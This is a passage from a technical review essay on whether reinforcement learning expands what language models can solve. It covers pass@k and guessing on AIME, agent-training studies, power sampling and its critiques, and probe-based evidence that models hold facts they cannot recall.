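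Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check whether correct answers came from valid reasoning. On GSM8K, each model solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same as before. Among the hardest of these, the base model solved seven, of which five had a valid solution, one did not and one was unclear. The trained model solved six, four of which had a valid solution.

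Some of these solutions are untidy but sound. In one, the base model has to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It derives a negative number of people, starts again, and reaches a contradiction. On the next try it sets up the right equation and gets 73, so the answer is not a random guess. But the AIME24 evidence for valid solutions to the hardest problems comes from only five problems.

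*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) shows how much guessing can affect both sides of the argument. Deng trained Mathstral-7B with a prompt that included a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem. At 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved about 72 per cent of the 2025 and 2026 AIME problems, compared with 55 to 64 per cent for the untrained model, depending on the exam and prompt format. Deng concludes that the training expanded what the model could solve.

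Yet 1,024 blind guesses would score 64 per cent, so the untrained model did no better than chance at that budget. Thirteen problems went from no correct answers to at least one, but one correct answer in thousands of samples could be luck. On one of Deng's most striking examples, pass@1024 rose from 0 to 84.4 per cent. With 2,048 samples per run, that score takes only about three correct answers, and blind guessing would average two. The training also kept the model's outputs more varied than the other methods Deng tried, and more varied outputs would probably include more distinct guesses. Guessing is a weaker explanation for another problem, on which pass@1024 rose from 0 to 100 per cent, because that would take around ten correct answers per run.

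Lucky guesses can make a model appear to lose abilities in training as well as gain them. On the 2024 exam, the base model reached the right answer on four problems that the trained model never did, but Deng found no valid solution to any of the four. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) also finds that lucky answers can greatly inflate pass@k on the 2025 exam. It flags solutions as suspect when the chance of reaching the right answer jumps late. So some of the base models' apparent advantage at high k on AIME problems is probably luck.

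Programming is a better test, because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there, which is their best reply to the objection about guessing. But these experiments started from models that had already had some post-training, and the base models may have differed in what they could do.

### Training that raises the whole curve

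Several 2026 studies found gains at every k they tested, even on problems with a single answer. *INFUSER* (2026), a training method tested on Qwen3-8B-Base, kept the trained model ahead of the base model on four mathematics benchmarks up to k = 128. Blind guessing would solve only 12 per cent of AIME problems with that many attempts, so guessing matters much less here. But on a benchmark of general reasoning, the base model overtook the trained one at k = 4. The researchers left out multiple-choice tests, where a few guesses cover every option.

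The order of training may explain the disagreement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-weight model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. On a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent, and pass@32 rose as well. When they first fine-tuned a copy on written solutions, which is the usual order, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that the fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning, narrows the range of the model's attempts.

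That cannot be the whole explanation, since the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight from base model to reinforcement learning, and their curves still crossed. The curves often crossed at tens or hundreds of attempts, but Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. Their unfinished models may also have had more left to learn from GSM8K than a fully trained Qwen model. Some runs from the earliest of these models failed to improve, and the reported gains exclude those runs. On the harder MATH problems, the method worked less well until the researchers added more mathematics to the original training text.

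Cai and colleagues took a different approach to problems that provide no signal. They sampled each model 256 times per problem to find problems just within or just beyond its reach. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

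This is good evidence that post-training can extend what a model solves within 256 attempts. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the worked solutions came from outside the model. About sixty examples cannot contain the answers to the test problems, but they can teach methods and habits, such as trying several approaches and checking the result. Cai and colleagues intended the examples to teach these, so the training includes some teaching, though most of it is practice.

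### Agents that use tools

The clearest disagreement with Yue and colleagues comes from work on agents, which carry out a task over many turns. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measure pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can take at most T turns. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool and gave it 64 attempts of up to five turns.

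The trained agent did best, relative to the original model, on questions that need two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find the director's name, so no number of attempts with one search each can gather the information it needs. On a single attempt, the original model was slightly ahead, at 36.3 per cent against 33.5. The two were level at about four attempts, and at 64 attempts the trained agent led by 81 per cent to 77. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with trained models ahead on a single attempt and the originals ahead over many.

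But the difference is only a few questions out of 100. The trained agent solved five that the original did not and failed one that the original solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each version solved three that the other did not, so six results can change without any real gain. The evidence that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation is stronger. A third version, fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, failed nine questions that the reinforcement-learning agent solved, and solved only one that the agent failed.

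Zhai and colleagues call their result an expansion of what the agent can do, but describe the mechanism as "reweighting". Training raised the probability of useful strategies that the model already had and added few new ones. The trained agent improved because it was better at turning the two searches into a correct answer, not because it searched more often than the original.

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, found a larger effect when training search agents starting from GLM 4.5 Air. On a task of writing reports from biomedical papers, one attempt after three rounds of training scored as well as the original model's best of eight attempts, and the best of two beat the original's best of 16. On another task, 37.2 per cent of the training questions that the original had failed 16 times became at least partly solved after training, even though the researchers had removed those questions from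 the training set.

The 37.2 per cent somewhat overstates the gain. A model that solves a question 2 per cent of the time fails 16 attempts in a row 72 per cent of the time, so the original model would have solved some of its "unsolved" questions if it had been tested again. Comparing best scores avoids this problem because it does not select questions on which the original did badly. Still, *KARL* tests no more than 16 attempts, and many of Yue and colleagues' base models needed more than that to catch up. GLM 4.5 Air had also already been post-trained, so the result concerns only what further training added.

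*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares agents before and after reinforcement learning on four kinds of task: programming, calling tools, querying databases and crossing a grid without falling into holes. The trained agents stayed ahead of the original model as the number of attempts grew. With attempts fixed at eight, however, their lead shrank or disappeared when turns were few, and on some tasks the original model did better.

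### Why long tasks may differ

Zhu and colleagues put the original and trained models in identical situations partway through a task. Although the trained model finishes more tasks, it made the better move in only 46.8 per cent of programming situations and 42.8 per cent of grid situations. After the researchers inserted a mistake, the trained model made the better next move about two-thirds of the time. It then finished 51.3 per cent of the grid tasks, against 38.6 per cent for the original, and 38.5 per cent of the programming tasks, against 22.9 per cent.

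Recovering from mistakes can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long task. For example, a task might have 50 steps, with a 20 per cent chance of a mistake at each one, and any uncorrected mistake might ruin the attempt. A model that never recovers succeeds with probability 0.8^50, or about once in 70,000 attempts. A model that makes just as many mistakes but corrects half of them succeeds with probability 0.9^50, or about once in 194. In 64 attempts, the first model has about a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the second about 28 per cent.

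In this example, what training added is ordinary, and the original model might also correct a mistake now and then. But it would have to act correctly many times in one attempt, and more attempts do not help much because each one has to get through all 50 steps. A short problem with a single answer may require only one unusual idea, which the original model will often produce within a few hundred attempts.

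Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in the probabilities. Individually, the trained agent's actions were only slightly less probable under the original model than that model's own actions. Over a whole successful attempt, the logarithms of the probability ratios added up to about 228, which makes the full text about 10^99 times as likely under the trained model. For the original model's own successful attempts, the sum was only 26. The 10^99 ratio concerns one exact sequence of words, and the original model might complete the task with any of countless others. The success rates are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

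Long tasks also depend on supporting skills that short ones may not need. When the search history grows too long, the agents in *KARL* summarise it and continue from the summary. On one benchmark, the original model answered 44 per cent of questions when it did both the searching and the summarising, and the trained model answered 57 per cent. When the original model searched and the trained model summarised, the score was 54 per cent. With the roles swapped, it was 46 per cent. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from deciding what to keep in the summary. An agent that discards a crucial document early may not recover within that attempt.

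These studies make it plausible that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do within a realistic number of attempts, especially on tasks with many dependent steps. They do not show that agents learn new kinds of action through this training. On a long enough task, an agent can go from almost never finishing to finishing often just by combining familiar actions more reliably.

### How many attempts are enough

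Whether a model "never" solves a problem depends on how many attempts it is given. For several of these studies, the table gives the largest number of attempts per problem and the highest success rate at which a model would still have at least a 5 per cent chance of failing every attempt.

| Study | Attempts | Success rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| *KARL* | 16 | 17% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 32 | 9% |
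| Zhai and colleagues | 64 | 4.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 256 | 1.2% |
| Yue and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.3% |

Sixteen failed attempts are weak evidence that a solution is absent, since even a model that succeeds one time in six could fail sixteen times in a row. A thousand failures are much stronger evidence, but on the AIME, a thousand random guesses would include the correct answer more often than not. Researchers therefore cannot rely on more attempts alone when problems have short answers. They have to check the reasoning or use tasks such as programming and formal proof, where a wrong method rarely passes.

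No finite number of attempts settles the question, and an infinite number would be worse. Zhai and colleagues define what an agent can do as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. But softmax gives every string a nonzero probability, so with plain sampling that set would include every problem whose answer the model can write down, and training could never add to it. Yue and colleagues argue instead that 128 to 1,024 attempts is a practical number, which makes their claim meaningful, but only for that many attempts.

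Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. If there is a reliable checker and someone is willing to pay for the attempts, the solution is latent at that cost. The search could take 16 billion tokens at 16,384 tokens per attempt, the most that Yue and colleagues allowed. Without a checker, nobody could pick out the one correct solution from the million attempts, so it would be absent for practical purposes.

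If the base model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, training could not simply have found that solution and made it more common. With eight attempts at a time, the model would produce it about once in every 125,000 visits to the problem. If the trained model solves the problem regularly, it has probably combined what it learned from easier problems, and it seems wrong to say that the base model held the result all along. If the base model succeeds once in 20 attempts, training has clearly revealed a solution that was already there. There is no natural dividing line between these cases, so reporting how many attempts a valid solution takes before and after training is more informative than asking whether the base model could produce it at all.

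## Reasoning problems: sampling the base model differently

Without a checker, the probability that a base model assigns to each of its attempts is one of the few clues to which is right. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed power sampling, which uses these probabilities to get better answers from a base model without training it. On several benchmarks, base models using this method scored close to or higher than the same models after reinforcement learning. This seemed to support the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more common. Tests published in October 2026 found smaller gains and cast doubt on the usual explanation for them.

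### Sharpening whole answers

Let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a complete answer x. Power sampling aims to draw each answer with probability

p(x)^α / Z, where Z = Σ_y p(y)^α,

and the sum runs over every possible answer y. At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling. At α = 4, the value Karan and Du used, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows without limit, only the most probable answer remains.

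Lowering the temperature to 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time, without accounting for what can follow. An example adapted from Karan and Du shows the difference. Suppose an answer has two steps, and the first is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. Only one second step can follow A, while three equally likely ones can follow B, so each complete answer that starts with B has a probability of 0.2. The table gives the chance of drawing each complete answer, in per cent.

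| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its only continuation | 40 | 16 | 84 |
| Each of the three answers starting with B | 20 | 28 | 5 |

The answer starting with A is the most probable of the four, but a low temperature makes it the least likely to appear, because B is the more probable first step. Greedy decoding would never produce it. Power sampling favours A because it compares complete answers. In a mathematics problem, B might be a vague opening that could lead almost anywhere, while A might begin a definite method.

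### How the sampler works

Nobody can compute Z, since it is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, in which Z cancels. Their version works as follows:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a position at random anywhere in the text so far, discard everything from there on, and generate it again.
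3. Replace the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, R), where R = [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)], and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then generate the next block, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The q terms correct for the generator proposing some texts more often than others. In the two-step example, suppose the current text is one of the B answers and the sampler starts again from the beginning at temperature 1. It proposes A with probability 0.4, and from A it would propose this B answer with probability 0.2. R is (0.4/0.2)^4 × (0.2/0.4) = 8, so the sampler always accepts the change to A. For the opposite change R is 1/8, so it accepts one time in eight. With enough steps, the sampler produces each answer in proportion to p(x)^α, but ten steps per block may be far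 too few.

The sampler doesn't use a checker. On average, each step rewrites half of the text so far, so the number of tokens generated grows with the square of the answer's length. For an average answer of 679 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Karan and Du estimate that the sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

### Scores against trained models

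Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. For the GRPO results, the same models were trained on a separate set of mathematics problems. The tests were MATH500, HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 multiple-choice science questions). The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
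|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| After GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

They concluded that base models can reason much better in a single attempt than current sampling methods reveal. With many attempts at each MATH500 problem, power sampling also kept up with the base model, while the GRPO model fell behind.

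However, lowering the sampling temperature alone produces most of the improvement on MATH500. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points, and power sampling adds the other 5.8.

The lead over GRPO in programming is less convincing. The largest lead, 59.8 points, was for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but GRPO had made that model worse at programming, so the gap mostly reflects a bad training run. For Qwen2.5-7B, the baseline is in doubt. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports a HumanEval score of 64.0 per cent with ordinary sampling, almost twice Karan and Du's figure and higher than the GRPO score. The two groups probably used different prompts or extracted the code differently.

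### Faster samplers and decision points

Later samplers cut the waiting time considerably. Azizi and colleagues' Power-SMC generates 64 candidate answers in parallel, weights each by how well it fits the target distribution, and from time to time copies the strong candidates over the weak ones. Karan and Du's sampler took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary decoding in their tests, while Power-SMC took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long, with similar or better accuracy on most benchmarks. Power-SMC still has to compute all 64 candidates, so it saves time rather than computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that another method cuts the delay more than tenfold.

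Other variants concentrate resampling where it matters in a text. A proof may depend on an early choice between induction and contradiction, with most of the text after that working out the details. If that choice comes at token 30 of 600, only 5 per cent of random cuts fall early enough to change it. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, cut more often where the entropy of the next token, a measure of the model's uncertainty, has just jumped. This improved accuracy over random cuts.

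Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also skip any block in which every token is nearly certain. Their sampler ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original at similar accuracy. When they returned to choosing positions at random within the remaining blocks, accuracy hardly changed on mathematics and programming but fell from 38.4 to 33.3 per cent on GPQA in one setting. That drop is only ten questions, so the speedup is better evidence that a few uncertain places matter most.

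### A test against stronger training

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler on three newer base models and compared it with versions of those models that they had trained with GRPO. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on MATH500. Ordinary sampling here used a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After GRPO |
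|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

Power sampling improved all three models by 2.4 to 3.5 points but left them about 10 or 11 points behind the trained versions, so it recovered 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from training. In Karan and Du's results for the two Qwen models, the equivalent shares were 61 and 70 per cent, with low-temperature sampling as the baseline. The new models gained less from power sampling and somewhat more from training, but the two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why.

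Power sampling also did not help the 4-billion-weight Qwen model solve a wider range of problems. With eight attempts at each of the 500 problems, the model solved 400 at least once using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling. Power sampling solved two problems that ordinary sampling did not, and ordinary sampling solved ten that power sampling did not. The higher single-attempt score came mainly from solving the same problems more reliably. Someone who has a way to check answers would do better to use the extra computation for ordinary samples, since eight per problem were enough to solve 82 per cent of the problems.

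Power sampling brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 9.6 to 13.8 per cent on the 2025 exam, but greedy decoding scored 13.3 with a small fraction of the compute. Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 20.0 to 16.7 per cent on the 2024 exam. Across the AIME responses, the share with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition almost doubled. Power sampling is prone to repetition because it favours high-probability text, and once a phrase has appeared several times, the model gives its next appearance a high probability.

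The sampler may be part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens but kept the original number of blocks and steps, so each step covered more text. Zhou and colleagues, who made cuts at uncertain points, do report gains on the 2026 AIME.

### Replacing a few decisions

Zhang and colleagues then asked how many of the base model's choices would have to change for it to match the trained model. At each token, they compared the two models' top choices. Where these differed, they used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. On 120 AIME problems, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, compared with 19.3 for the trained model. The method recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training while replacing about 4 per cent of the tokens.

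The word "Alright" accounted for a good part of this. The trained model habitually began its answers with it, and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2 per cent with no further help. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve these extra problems some of the time. "Alright" probably steers the model towards text in which someone works through a problem at length.

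The later replacements are harder to interpret. Answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so 4 per cent is about 250 tokens per answer, enough to outline a solution. Most replacements were ordinary changes of wording, but when the researchers used the base model's own top choice at the same places, the score was only 14.7 per cent. The trained model's choices were therefore useful for more than making the text less random. Simple rules could not reproduce them. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" after formulas, when the base model was about to start a new section, cut accuracy to 4.5 per cent.

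*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports much the same result. Replacing 1 to 4 per cent of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices reproduced the trained model's accuracy, while random alternatives from the base model's 20 most probable tokens did not help.

These experiments show that base models can carry out most of a solution once something else has made the important choices, but not that they could have made those choices themselves. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a reasoning model with 8 billion weights chose about 8 per cent of the tokens in place of a base model with 0.6 billion, and the pair recovered most of the larger model's ability. The larger model's tokens bring in information from outside the base model, as does a prompt that contains the answer.

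### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers do not draw answers in proportion to p(x)^α with realistic amounts of computation. As α rises, Karan and Du's sampler accepts almost any change that makes the text more probable and rejects almost everything else, so it moves to a nearby probable answer and gets stuck there, even over 400 steps. In Power-SMC, a few candidates soon hold nearly all the weight. By the end of one run, the 64 candidates shared only six distinct beginnings.

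If the samplers mainly search for probable text, a simpler search should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. On MATH500, this scored 70.0, 76.9 and 45.6 per cent with three models, compared with 70.6, 76.9 and 46.6 for Power-SMC. On GPQA, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than Power-SMC, but generating complete answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token scored slightly higher than Power-SMC with all three models.

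Choosing only among finished answers is not always enough, though. When Azizi and colleagues drew 64 answers and kept the most probable, the score on MATH500 was more than four points lower than with Power-SMC for both models they tried. Discarding weak attempts early seems to help on mathematics, whether or not the sampler reaches its target.

Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to produce the target distribution directly. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, this gave the best results of any method they tried, 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and 41.0 on GPQA. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, fine-tuning did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 and no better than a low temperature on GPQA. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B began to give uselessly short answers, and they could not report a score for it.

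Short answers result from the target itself, because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1. A 20-token reply with an average probability of 0.5 per token has a probability of about 10^-6. A careful 600-token solution has a probability below 10^-27, even if its tokens average 0.9. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the gap far larger. Base models can give short, useless replies enough probability for this to matter, while post-trained models have usually learned how long an answer should be.

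The fine-tuning may not have reached the target exactly either, because its measure of the remaining distance includes the unknown Z. But if getting closer to the target makes a base model's answers worse, accurate sampling cannot have produced Karan and Du's gains. Their sampler may have worked partly because it stopped well short of its target.

### When probable answers are right

Searching for probable text helps only if probable answers tend to be correct. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested this for eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. In most comparisons across different questions, the answers a model gave higher probability were correct more often, especially after post-training. But a sampler has to choose among answers to the same question, and among those the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark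 except MATH500, where it was positive. MATH500 is also where power sampling has given some of its most consistent gains. The correlation was stronger on questions the model answered correctly more often, which may help explain why power sampling helped so little on AIME.

Power sampling can make each answer more likely to be right but a majority vote among several answers less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that it lowered the score of a majority vote among eight answers in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40 per cent, the most common wrong answer has 30 per cent, and rare wrong answers share the rest. If power sampling removes the rare answers and raises the right answer to 45 per cent and the common wrong answer to 55 per cent, a single sample is more likely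 to be right, but the vote will usually go to the wrong answer.

The two-step example at the start of this section can show the same weakness. If A is a tempting mistake and the three B answers are different routes to the correct result, ordinary sampling is right 60 per cent of the time and power sampling only 16 per cent. Karan and Du were right that some good solutions are more probable as wholes than step-by-step sampling suggests, and on MATH500 power sampling makes them easier to obtain without a checker. But power sampling can only favour outputs to which the model already gives a high probability. These may be common mistakes or replies that stop too early, and in fiction the most predictable continuation is often dull.

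## Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Power sampling does not help with facts for which a model almost never generates the right answer, even in a thousand samples. But if someone proposes the right answer, the model scores it above every wrong one for some of these facts. These cases are the clearest evidence that a model can hold an answer that sampling does not find.

### Knowledge as ranking

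Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by comparing possible answers. For a given question, they collect plausible answers, some correct and some wrong, and use information from the model to give each one a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that way of scoring, is

K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs).

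If every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, K is 1. Random scores would give about 0.5.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when prompted to judge it. An internal score uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute while producing an output. For this score, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state for a question and a proposed answer and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

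One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The two correct answers and four wrong ones form eight pairs. The generation probability ranked three of them correctly, the model's own judgement five, and the probe all eight. The probe's K is therefore perfect, but K depends only on ranking, and the probe put the chance that "Volvo Buses" was correct at only 46.5 per cent and gave "Volvo" 8 per cent.

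The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions and three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model mark them, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it was missing. The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and every kind of fact. On average, K was 40 per cent higher (0.7 rather than 0.5, for example). The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

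For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet for 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never generated it. The figure falls to 7.2 per cent when counting only cases where no other wording of the answer had appeared and the answer's probability was below 1 per cent. These results are unlikely to be luck, because questions about spouses drew an average of about 200 different answers each, and a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

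The probe was still rather poor at selecting correct answers. With greedy decoding, the models answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to only 23.7 per cent, although the samples included a correct answer for 44.3 per cent of the questions. Adding the correct answer to the candidates when it was missing raised the score to 32.0 per cent. So the probe could identify some correct answers that these models had failed to generate, but it missed many that they had generated.

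### What the probe might be reading

A probe is itself a trained model, so the knowledge it appears to find might come from its own training. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions about other facts and removed overlaps with the test questions. This training can teach a probe how correct answers generally differ from wrong ones in the hidden states, but not the facts being tested, such as whom a particular person married.

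Another worry is that probes detect whether a question is easy, not whether an answer is correct. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes that use only the question to predict whether a model will answer correctly. A probe on the hidden states of a different model of similar size usually predicted this about as well as a probe on the model's own. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some information specific to a model's own memory for facts, but much of what these probes detect is the difficulty of the question. Gekhman and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question.

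The probe might also have learned to favour text to which the model assigns high probability, because in the probe's training examples the correct answer was always the model's greedy answer and the wrong one was sampled at a high temperature. That preference alone cannot explain the 9 per cent, because it would rank an answer the model never generates near the bottom.

The wording of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. High-temperature samples can be untidy, whereas the answers Gekhman and colleagues added from the dataset were clean. Their probe may therefore have learned partly to score clean, well-formed names higher. Adding wrong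 names from the same dataset that the model had also never generated would be a good check.

Villuri and colleagues' main experiment shows that apparently hidden knowledge may be visible in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time because "yes" always scored higher than "no". The gap between the two scores was still larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89 per cent of the time. A probe of the model's hidden states ranked the valid conclusion higher 96 per cent of the time. Moving the cut-off between the answers raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without access to the hidden states. In a version with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output scores was less than one percentage point.

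A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because moving it leaves the ranking unchanged. But the probe was trained on labelled examples while the external scores used no training, and a better way of reading the output probabilities might close some of the gap. This difference matters less for whether sampling misses answers that a model holds, because a model that reliably judges an answer to be correct but never generates it can recognise something it cannot recall, whether the evidence comes from its hidden states or its output.

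### Separating encoding from recall

Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, so a high K does not show that a model could ever produce the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a test that requires the model to produce it. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they tested whether the model had encoded the fact, meaning that the model could reproduce it in its original setting, and whether the model could recall it without that setting.

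To test encoding, they gave the model the opening of the article, up to the point where the answer appears. In one version the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a question about what came next. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of eight attempts were right in either version. To test recall, they asked four short questions without the passage. In the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, for example, the band's name comes before that of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks for the bassist, the reverse question asks for the band, and each comes in two wordings. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model got more than half of its attempts right on each of the four questions.

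GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, leading models when the tests were run, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when answering directly, and 11 to 12 per cent when they could write out their reasoning first. On this evidence, most of their remaining errors concern facts they have stored.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests but as recalled only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of facts but recall only 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent, even though the tests were equally hard. Real results are not independent, especially for two wordings of the same question, so the true effect is smaller. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded. It could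 produce the rest, about one in six, in context but not from a short question.

The passage might also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that they judged guessable from the context, and the answer never appears in the passage. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts from the same passages, so the passages alone do not make the answers obvious, but a larger model may guess better. Testing the models on facts from after their training cutoff, as Cooper and colleagues did to measure this kind of guessing, would have been a stronger control.

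Facts from rarely visited pages are particularly hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the facts it had encoded from the least-viewed fifth and 84.6 per cent of those from the most-viewed fifth, so the gap in recall was about four times the gap in encoding.

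Reverse questions are also harder for most models. GPT-5 scored 82.9 per cent on direct questions and 74 per cent on reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Multiple choice makes questions easier in both directions, because a model need only reject three wrong options, so the easier format cannot explain why the gap disappears. The models seem to have stored a link between the two names that they can use to check an answer but not always to find one.

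Larger models encode more facts but do not necessarily get better at recalling them. Small models fail mostly because they have not encoded the fact, but as models grow, more of their failures involve facts they have encoded and cannot recall. Between the 1-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts neither encoded nor recalled fell from 85 to 23 per cent, while the share encoded but not recalled rose to 40 per cent without thinking and 33 per cent with it.

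Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models trained to reason had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. These are single facts that need no chain of deduction, so the written reasoning probably helps a model reach stored information. These models also gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts, so thinking does more than make their guesses more varied. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that forcing reasoning models to skip their thinking lowered recall by 6.9 per cent on average.

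### Supplying the first token

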